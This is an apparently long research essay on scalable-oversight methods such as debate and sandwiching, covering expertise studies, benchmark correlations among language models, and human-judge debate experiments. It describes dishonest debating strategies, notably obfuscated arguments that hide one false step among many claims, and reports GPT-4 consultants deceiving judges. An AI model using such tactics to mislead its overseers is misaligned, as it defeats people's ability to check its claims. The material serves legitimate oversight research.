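Experts seem to be better than novices at judging cases within their own field. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical specialists and novices looked for blasts, immature cells whose presence in the blood can be a sign of leukaemia. The specialists were better at telling blasts from other cells in all eight versions of the task, clearly in seven and marginally in the eighth. People become reluctant to report a target when they see few of them, but when the observers were getting feedback, a drop in the share of blasts from 50% to 20% changed the specialists' reporting threshold less than the novices'. This is relevant to oversight because a supervisor may have to look for occasional errors in work that is mostly right.

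In *Don't overthink it*, experts and novices looked for errors in diagrams of business processes, and the experts reported more nonexistent errors than the novices did. The researchers suspect that the experts expected defects and read complications into the simple diagrams. In a debate, a critic with this habit would waste the judge's time, and the judge might learn to ignore the critic even when it was right.

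Easy material can also hide a difference in skill. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes proficiency tests on which professional fingerprint examiners did exceptionally well, but researchers found that people with no experience could also get many of the cases right. Some people regarded as experts have no real advantage in skill. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against identifying experts by their credentials or reputation. Their example is an astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. An experimenter who needs two parties to differ in their ability to find flaws should therefore test both on flaws about as subtle as those the debate will contain.

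### Detecting lies and being believed

A debate judge has to work out who is lying, so experimenters might want to recruit people who are good at this, but such people are hard to find. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they erred towards believing people.

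Judges also seem to differ very little in how well they detect deception. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, cite a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which accuracy depended more on who was speaking than on who was judging. Their own study, in which people judged speakers in a native and a foreign language, found no individual differences in the ability to detect deception. If people barely differ in this skill, a cleverer or better educated judge would probably not be much harder to deceive by manner alone.

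These experiments generally gave the judges nothing to check a statement against. A physicist who hears a false claim about orbits knows it is false without studying the speaker's face. Expertise therefore helps a debater catch an opponent's lies about the subject, but it does not help the lay judge, who has to decide which expert to believe.

Judges may believe whoever seems more competent. People strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence, and *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the two. An expert who is at ease with the subject should therefore seem honest on either side of the debate, so knowledge may well make people more persuasive without favouring the truth. This inference is indirect, because these studies did not measure subject knowledge and persuasiveness in the same people. They do suggest that speakers vary a good deal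 in how believable they are, so the result of a debate experiment with only a handful of debaters could depend heavily on who happened to sign up.

### Explaining a subject to beginners

Knowing more can make a person worse at predicting what others will find difficult. OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, describes a 1999 experiment by Pamela Hinds in which people estimated how long a beginner would take to learn simple mobile phone tasks, such as saving a voicemail message. The more expert the people estimating were, the more they underestimated the time.

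Tullis and Feder (2022) studied the same bias, the curse of knowledge, by having participants gain expertise during the experiments. In each of four experiments, participants spent several rounds studying trivia questions and estimating what percentage of novices would know the answers. Learning the answers made them worse at predicting what the novices knew. Because the same people made estimates as they learned, the result can't be due to preexisting differences between people who become experts and people who don't. Tullis and Feder also note that teachers of many ages and subjects systematically overestimate their students' knowledge, so hiring a teacher as the debater would not obviously solve the problem. Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help much either.

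Experts may also overestimate how well they explain things. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people with more expertise were more confident that they could explain a wide range of topics, but were surprised by the gaps in their understanding when they had to explain them fully. More educated people overestimated their understanding of the subject they had studied formally, but judged themselves accurately on topics they had picked up informally.

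A physicist is still a better teacher of orbital mechanics than a layperson, who doesn't know the subject. But the layperson is better at the narrower skill of anticipating where a beginner will go wrong, so the two have crossing skill profiles. Debate depends on that narrower skill. In the debate on theoretical computer science that Irving and Askell describe, the layperson couldn't follow the honest expert, who had failed to anticipate where a beginner would go wrong.

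### Knowing what one does not know

Experts are generally better than non-experts at knowing the limits of their knowledge, but not at recognizing when they are wrong. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong.

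Han and Dunning also used a measure called Murphy's resolution. Sort a person's answers by stated confidence, and let *o<sub>j</sub>* be the share correct at confidence level *j*, *n<sub>j</sub>* the number of answers there, *N* the total number of answers and *ō* the overall share correct. Resolution is

Σ *n<sub>j</sub>*(*o<sub>j</sub>* − *ō*)² / *N*.

Somebody who is 90% sure of some answers and 60% sure of others, but gets three quarters of each group right, has a resolution of zero, because their stated confidence doesn't help predict which answers are right. Experts' resolution was about as low as non-experts'. This may be partly because resolution cannot exceed *ō*(1 − *ō*), where *ō* is the share of answers a person gets right. A person who is right 90% of the time can reach at most 0.09, against 0.24 for one who is right 60% of the time. Confident mistakes are still a problem for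 sandwiching, because if the experts who write the answer key are as sure of their wrong answers as non-experts are of theirs, researchers can't rely on the experts' stated confidence to find errors in the key.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that people who know a subject are less likely to claim knowledge they don't have, while people who consider themselves experts are more likely to. Experimenters who recruit experts by asking volunteers to rate their own expertise could therefore select for perceived expertise rather than actual knowledge.

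### When an expert and a non-expert make a usable pair

A supporter of human proxy studies can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a moderate correlation is enough when the gap is large and the skills are close. A physicist might be four standard deviations ahead of a layperson in knowledge of physics. If that knowledge has a correlation of 0.5 with a second skill, the physicist will also be ahead in the second skill 95% of the time. The correlation across the whole population is probably higher still for solving problems, judging answers and finding flaws within one field, because all three draw on much of the same knowledge. The argument is convincing for these skills, subject to the proviso about very easy material, and experts in a sandwiching study need little beyond them except to be right.

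Using experts and non-experts as stand-ins works less well for the other skills that debate depends on. An expert is likely to be better calibrated than a layperson on average, though not about her own mistakes. She will probably seem more credible, but equally so when she is lying. There is little reason to expect her to be better at telling from someone's manner that they are lying or, if she is the judge, at resisting a persuasive speaker on a subject outside her field.

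Recruiting a greater expert does not help with a skill that is unrelated to knowledge of the subject, and it backfires if the two are negatively related. Knowledge and the ability to anticipate a beginner's mistakes may be related in this way. Suppose their correlation is −0.2. Someone with four standard deviations more knowledge than another person would then be better at anticipating mistakes only 28% of the time. An experimenter who replaces a graduate student with a professor may therefore get a debater who is better at catching the opponent's errors but worse at getting the judge to see them.

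## How far skills go together in language models

Language models that score higher on one test usually score higher on others too. Scores on different tests are more strongly correlated among models than among people, although this does not rule out a mix of strengths that is unusual in people.

### Correlations between benchmark scores

The tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected benchmark scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models, discarded those that looked like variants of one another, and analysed the remaining 591 on twelve tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and subject knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

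Other studies have used different models and tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 era on tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used published results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had scores on all five of its core tests.

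| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together explaining 82% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor explaining 66%, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, explaining 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, explaining 90% |

The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on one benchmark therefore predicts its scores in other categories nearly as well as its scores in the same category.

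The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found are comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). A general factor could still underlie these, because comprehension correlates with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The statistical fit was also poor, with so few models. Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50), which suggests that training can make abilities diverge.

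Tests that psychologists would group together do not always correlate strongly in language models. Ilić and Gignac expected their twelve tests to form four groups known from research on people, but the four-group analysis gave no interpretable solution. Their lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Correcting for the unreliability of such short sets raises it only to about 0.44. A test of law and ethics, however, correlated at 0.98 with a test of health knowledge.

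### How much comes from pooling unlike models

In a group of six-year-olds and adults, height would correlate strongly with vocabulary, because the adults are taller and know more words. Differences in model size may likewise raise the correlations between benchmark scores. The samples include models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and models with over a hundred billion. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54. Epoch AI also cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

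Kearns's (2025) master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is the most direct attempt to remove the effect of model size. It covers 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its size and correlated the prediction errors between tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, about what psychologists find in people. Krakauer similarly used release dates to subtract the general improvement over time, and the share of variation explained by the first component dropped from 90% to 77%.

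Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. In the simplest analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks share. Kearns prefers a version that includes model size and also rescales the scores to allow for their S-shaped rise with ability. In that version, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. A third version, with the rescaling but without model size, gave almost the same factors, at 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to have split mainly because of the rescaling. The drop in the correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters, but much of the correlation remains.

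Whether to remove the effect of size depends on which models an experiment compares. If a small model supervises a large one, the difference in size is part of the capability gap, so the correlation across all models is the relevant one. If two large models of similar size debate, the lower correlation, with the effect of size removed, is a better guide. If one model leads another by one standard deviation on one task, the calculation used earlier for pairs of people gives it a 72% chance of leading on a second task when the correlation is 0.64, and a 65% chance when it is 0.48.

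The correlations may also be weakening. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers specialising, for example by training models for coding or for long chains of reasoning. With so few models in each group, however, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the change.

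His most striking result is a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. This would make a model's coding skill almost no guide to its knowledge, but the sample is again very small. Only nine models had scores on all six tests, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.69. The models with MMLU-Pro scores are also mostly recent, and recent models do so well on HumanEval that their scores vary too little to show much correlation with anything.

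Krakauer also argues that models trade some skills off against others. After he removed the first component from the scores on five tests, seven of the ten correlations were negative and the average was −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce that average. If the first component weights the five tests about equally, as it does here, then a model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its general level on one test has to be below it on another. Let each remainder have variance σ² and let ρ be the average correlation between them. The variance of their sum is

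5σ² + 20ρσ² = 0,

so ρ = −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and so did coding and primary-school arithmetic, at 0.53, so there may be two smaller clusters of skill beneath the general one.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography*. They warn that overall leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise and that it is unclear when a difference in rank reflects a difference in capability. Still, these very different samples have all produced mostly positive correlations between skills, of at least moderate size. A model that is well ahead of another in mathematics will probably be ahead in coding and reading too.

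### Oversight skills missing from the tests

Debate and sandwiching depend on six skills, and mathematics, coding and reading questions mostly measure one of them, solving the task. The tests analysed by Ilić and Gignac, Burnell and colleagues, and Krakauer require a model to produce or select an answer. They don't measure whether it can persuade a listener, resist a persuasive speaker, or tell a judge which step of an opponent's argument is wrong.

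BIG-Bench Hard comes closest to testing how well models judge answers and find flaws. One of its tasks requires models to judge whether an argument's conclusion follows. Another, the task most like finding a flaw, requires them to identify the kind of error in a translation. Kearns had to leave out the translation task because the leaderboard did not report it for every model. Some pairs of the 19 remaining tasks had very low correlations. For example, the correlation was 0.11 between recognising plausible statements about sport and working out who is telling the truth in a chain of people who accuse one another of lying.

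A strong general factor can also miss a skill that psychologists regard as central. Raven's matrices, in which people complete a three-by-three grid of patterns, are the standard test of human abstract reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a picture version to ten recent models and found a correlation of only 0.09 between their scores and their average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result shows why researchers can't assume that a new skill will follow the general factor, even when existing benchmarks agree closely. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise finds that one dimension dominates the results of 39 benchmarks, but that a second pattern, named after Anthropic's Claude models, remains when that dimension is removed.

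### Measuring one model against people

None of these correlations describes how a particular model's strengths compare with a person's. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. The authors work at Google DeepMind. They first express the model's score on each task in human standard deviations from the human average:

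*z<sub>i</sub>* = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *μ<sub>i</sub>*) / *σ<sub>i</sub>*,

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score on task *i*, and *μ<sub>i</sub>* and *σ<sub>i</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores. They then clip extreme values, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without clipping, a single task on which the model is vastly superhuman could swamp all the others. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped values across the *N* tasks:

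*J* = √( Σ(*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z̄*)² / *N* ),

where *z̄* is their mean. An index of zero means that the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition paper with 15 questions. ARC-AGI-1 is a visual reasoning test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

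| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | *z* | Gemini 3 Pro | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values of *z*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's values are 3.01 apart, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little in mathematics and a lot in visual reasoning, so the distance shrank and the index fell to 0.91.

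Two tasks are far too few to describe a model's profile, and Morris and colleagues use them only to illustrate the method. The tasks also have different human baselines, with people who sit a difficult competition for mathematics and a group closer to the general public for visual reasoning. An ordinary adult would solve few if any of the competition problems, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if they were compared with the general public. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Changing the comparison group changes the index by about as much as a new generation of the model did.

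The models' index values should also be compared with those of individual people, whose skills are uneven too. If two skills correlate at 0.5, the difference between a randomly chosen person's two *z* values has a standard deviation of 1, and the average index is about 0.40. Under these assumptions, about one person in 14 would have an index at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in 400 would have one at least as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

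For oversight, the sign of each *z* matters more than the spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the average person in these samples have crossing profiles because the model is ahead in mathematics and behind in visual reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead in both, so the gap is uniform in direction on these two tasks, even though the index is well above zero. A model that scores 0.1 above the human average on one task and 0.1 below on the other would have a crossing profile but an index of only 0.1. An experimenter choosing human stand-ins would learn more from the separate *z* values than from the index, and more still from comparing the model with the people who will actually judge.

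### Skills that come apart

Some early studies of language models found gaps between abilities that people can hardly imagine having separately. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented facts stated in one direction, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. The models could not then say who had composed the piece. Similarly, GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so the difficulty was with recalling it from training.

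This would matter in a debate because the opponent chooses how to state a claim. A debater might know a fact in one direction but fail to recall it when rebutting a false claim requires it in the other. A human expert who knew the fact would be much less likely to miss the connection. Debaters that can search for documents should have less trouble, because a search puts the relevant statement in the prompt.

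People generally have to understand a kind of text or picture before they can produce a good one. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tested whether this also holds for models. They asked models to create something, then to pick the right answer from several options or answer questions about what they had made. Models often produced better work than people but did worse on these tests of understanding. The quality of a model's work was also a weaker guide to its understanding than it was for people.

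In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared three abilities that matter directly for oversight: writing an answer, telling good answers from bad ones, and describing what is wrong with a bad one. They trained models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they had missed. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed to have relevant knowledge that they could not, or did not, put into a critique. Such a model could be a good judge of answers but a disappointing debater, because a debater has to show the flaw to somebody else.

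Those models are now old, and newer ones may not have the same gaps. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of their tests repeats the contrast between producing and selecting an answer. It presents Raven's matrices made of text strings, and the model either writes the missing string or chooses it from eight options. The nine people who tried it did about equally well both ways on average (44% and 43%). Models differed much more:

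| Model | Chose the right option | Wrote a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |

GPT-5 was better at writing an answer than at choosing one, consistent with West and colleagues' findings, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast were better at choosing. This may be partly because the researchers had switched off extended reasoning for those two models on this test. They found that switching it off generally helped models choose among the eight options, apparently because the wrong options distracted models that reasoned at length. A debate judge also chooses between answers that others supply, so a model that reasons longer will not necessarily judge better.

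The debaters in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were likewise better at judging solutions than at producing them. Recent models therefore still show a gap between the two skills, but which one is stronger depends on the task, the model and the settings, so experimenters can't apply a fixed correction.

A memory test by Haznitrama and colleagues shows a gap that has no obvious human counterpart. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens, and each token moves to a new box once the player finds it. The eleven people who took the test made most of their mistakes because they forgot which boxes they had opened. A written record of their moves raised their average score from 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. Adding a text description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989,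 although the text contained no new information. People's scores did not differ significantly between the text and picture versions.

Models can also lose track of something they have already worked out. In a card-sorting test, the player has to discover a hidden rule and then notice when it changes. When the weaker models saw the cards as images, they made most of their mistakes after finding the right rule. They stopped following it or went back to a rule that earlier feedback had ruled out. A debater with this weakness might find the flaw in an opponent's argument and then lose track of it in later turns.

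### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

Some evidence suggests that models are catching up in areas where they used to fall below people. In visual reasoning, the weak point in Morris and colleagues' example, Gemini models moved from below the human average to above it in one generation, with Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested matched or exceeded people on the text versions of the matrices, memory and card-sorting tests.

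As language models become more capable, they may also come to find the same things difficult as people do. For each person and model, Haznitrama and colleagues ranked the versions of their memory and card-sorting tests by how well that person or model did on them. The median correlation between two people's rankings was 0.79. The correlation with people's rankings was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, but near zero or negative for the other eight models, some of which did relatively better where people struggled. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are among the most capable of the ten, but the link between capability and similarity to people is an inference from ten models, eleven people and a handful of test versions.

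People who doubt that unevenness is going away can point out that a test stops showing it once models reach the top score. On Morris and colleagues' two tasks, a model with perfect marks would be 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean in mathematics and 1.57 above in visual reasoning. Its index would be 0.47, however much its two abilities really differed. The fall in the index from 1.50 to 0.91 mostly reflects real progress on a weakness, but a further fall towards 0.47 would partly reflect the limits of the tests.

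A new test can also reveal a weakness that older ones miss. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average person on both of Morris and colleagues' tasks and made no mistakes on the easy picture version of Haznitrama and colleagues' memory test. On the hard picture version, it averaged 0.79, while people with the same written record averaged 0.96. Its score on the hard version also varied a lot between three identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even less consistent, averaging 0.41 on the easy version with a standard deviation of 0.38. A single run can therefore make a model look much more or much less uneven than it usually is.

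Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different training data might make a model's skills more even, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers might make them less even, because it rewards progress towards specific goals. Krakauer adds that developers optimise their models for known benchmarks. Both points suggest that a weakness is likely to shrink once somebody publishes a test for it, but they give less reason to expect this for skills without a test.

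Some evidence suggests that models are becoming less uneven on tasks that researchers can score automatically, but it comes from only a few models and a few tests. These tests don't show whether the same is true of skills such as explaining a flaw to a listener who has misunderstood the question.

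## Debate experiments with human judges

Experimenters can put two debaters in front of a human judge to test whether a debater can make the judge see a flaw. Researchers ran the best-known of these experiments between 2019 and 2024. In the earliest, the debaters understood physics better than the judge. In the later ones, they had read a text that the judge could not read or could only skim.

### Physics debates and obfuscated arguments

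*Writeup* (2020) describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need little calculation. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but preferred physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to a layperson, and they thought debate would have to overcome that difficulty.

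Free-text debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. The researchers therefore made each debater state a few separate claims, and each new round dealt with a single objection. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but water spills only if the total displacement of ice and air increases, and it doesn't. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and air together, depending on which step the opponent attacked.

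To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which meaning has since become convenient. Human debaters are an awkward substitute for AI systems here, whatever their skill, because they can't be copied as a language model can. The researchers therefore proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate should answer instead.

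The team had no such remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report that, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. In their formal logic example, a debater defending a false claim *F* chooses a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as not, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, but which one depends on whether *A* is true. The debater can then split both claims again in a similar way. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false, so after *k* rounds exactly one of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> claims is false.

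After ten rounds, the honest debater faces 1,024 claims and can only say that each has about a one in a thousand chance of being false. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge will find it hard to tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments about physics and found that the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure about a single step to decide correctly.

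After poor results with ordinary online workers, Barnes and Christiano accepted as judges only people who answered all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The judges were therefore not simply careless, and the capability gap was mostly in physics knowledge. The honest debaters could solve the problem and knew that the opposing answer was wrong, but they could not say where the error was. An expert usually has all of these abilities, but an opponent who chooses the argument can look for cases where the expert has only some of them.

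Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer they could not prove to a layperson step by step. The experts rely on concepts the layperson lacks, and on a sense of which approach will work, gained from many similar problems. That sense does not help them find a false step in an argument that takes a different approach.

These debates show that the strategy exists, but not how often it would win. The researchers were trying to break the protocol and, according to a reply under the post, had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. The reply adds that models might use the strategy better than people, in which case human debates would understate its danger. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still called the strategy the primary failure mode for a central claim of their safety case. Prover-estimator debate only partly removes it.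 Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that some problems may have only unstable arguments, and that their protocol cannot distinguish true from false among those.

### Two null results with limited reading time

Later experimenters went back to stories, mostly using QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts. Writers earned a 50-cent bonus when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, and 10 cents when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended.

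The judges were 194 online workers who could open the whole story but had only 90 seconds, so they differed from the writers mainly in reading time. The researchers had selected the writers for writing convincing arguments, but nothing in the design made them better reasoners than the judges.

The excerpts seemed to help the judges, but the arguments did not. For about half of the questions, earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting both with and without a time limit. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and excerpts, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

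The same workers judged under all three conditions, so the experiment also shows whether people who did well under one did well under another. The correlation between workers' scores was 0.43 for having the story alone and having everything, but only 0.15 for having excerpts and having excerpts with arguments. Some workers did as few as ten tasks per condition, and scores based on so few answers are too noisy to correlate strongly. These low correlations are therefore not good evidence that weighing arguments is a separate skill from weighing excerpts.

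In that experiment, neither writer had replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired ten writers to write counter-arguments to the existing arguments. They kept the better-performing half of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments too. The differences were not statistically significant. Under a new scoring rule that made abstaining the better choice for judges less than 75% sure, they were wrong 13.7% of the time without the arguments and 13.3% with them.

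Both experiments compared debate with a strong baseline. Judges who saw no arguments still saw the excerpts that the writers on both sides had chosen, so they already had much of what an expert could give them. The experiments therefore measured how much the writers' arguments added to those excerpts, and there was no detectable benefit.

### Practised debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from judges, let them question the debaters, and compared debate with consultancy instead of with a set of excerpts. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. All of them were recruited both to debate and to judge, so debaters and judges had the same range of skill and differed mainly in whether they had read the story.

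Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimate that someone with the full story would reach about 92.5%. Debates took fewer rounds than consultancies (2.7 on average, against 4.0). They revealed only 3.5% of the story, less than consultants quoted, so the advantage of debate cannot come just from showing the judge more text. The average judge scored −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. Judges facing a consultant would have done better on average by answering 50% immediately, which scores −1.

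The difference in accuracy is only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the conditions were not perfectly matched, because the researchers introduced consultancy four months after debates began. The consultancy baseline also makes debate look somewhat better, because the consultant has to lie half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI advice, instead uses *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

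Michael and colleagues also examined sessions in which judges chose wrongly, about 25 debates and 25 consultancies. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story, despite being practised and having access to the text. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in a third, the judge stopped after a single round or straight after changing sides. In the consultancies, the most common problem (52%) was that the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

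Some judges did much better than others. The best two judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them, and the top half were each right at least 90% of the time. People differ very little in how well they detect lies from someone's manner, so being able to check quotations may have let differences in skill show. But judges averaged only about eight debates each, so chance must explain part of the spread.

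### What hiding a text does and does not test

Experiments that pair a physicist with a layperson depend on how skills correlate across people. Hiding a text from the judge removes most of this dependence, because the experimenter decides who gets the knowledge. It then doesn't matter whether knowledge correlates with skill at persuasion at 0.2 or 0.8 in the population. Debaters and judges remain roughly equal in reasoning, criticism and resistance to persuasion, and exactly equal on average if the same people take both roles equally often. For questions about access to information, this design is cleaner than recruiting experts.

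However, hiding a text from the judge also leaves out much of what a more capable system would bring, such as the ability to follow inferences that the judge cannot, or much greater skill at exploiting the judge's mistakes. A judge who reads a quoted sentence from a story usually understands it about as well as the debater does, but a judge in a physics debate can read a true statement about displacement and still not see why it matters. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to gaps in reasoning or persuasion. They also say their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies, and the physics debates suggest at least one that they could have missed.

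The judge also needs a way to verify what the debaters quote. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Much of what a language model has learned in training has no source that it could quote to a judge.

Hidden texts may therefore explain much of debate's success. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with language models as judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly when the debaters had no hidden text.

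### Making debaters more persuasive without giving them more knowledge

If two debaters have read the same story but one is more persuasive, the experimenter can isolate the effect of persuasiveness. Michael and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 debate before human judges. Khan and colleagues used only language models as debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, with three rounds of argument and verified quotations. They trained and selected 21 human judges, and also used language models as judges. One of these was GPT-4-Turbo, which differed from the GPT-4-Turbo debaters only in not having the story.

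| Experiment | Debaters or consultants | Judges | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% |

The 88% does not show that GPT-4-Turbo debated better than the students. Khan and colleagues' human judges were already right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, while most of Michael and colleagues' judges started close to 50%. The two teams also selected their judges differently.

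In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had the same story as the human debaters but used it badly. It quoted about a third as much new text per round, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. When defending the wrong answer as a consultant, GPT-4 deceived the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one. Irving and Askell had worried that human debaters would be too honest to represent AI systems, but in 2023 people were the better liars, perhaps because developers had trained GPT-4 to be honest.

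Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy by 6 percentage points in debate and lowered it by 6 in consultancy. This fits the idea that persuasion helps the honest side in debate and mostly helps liars in consultancy. But if the judgements are treated as independent, this 12-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

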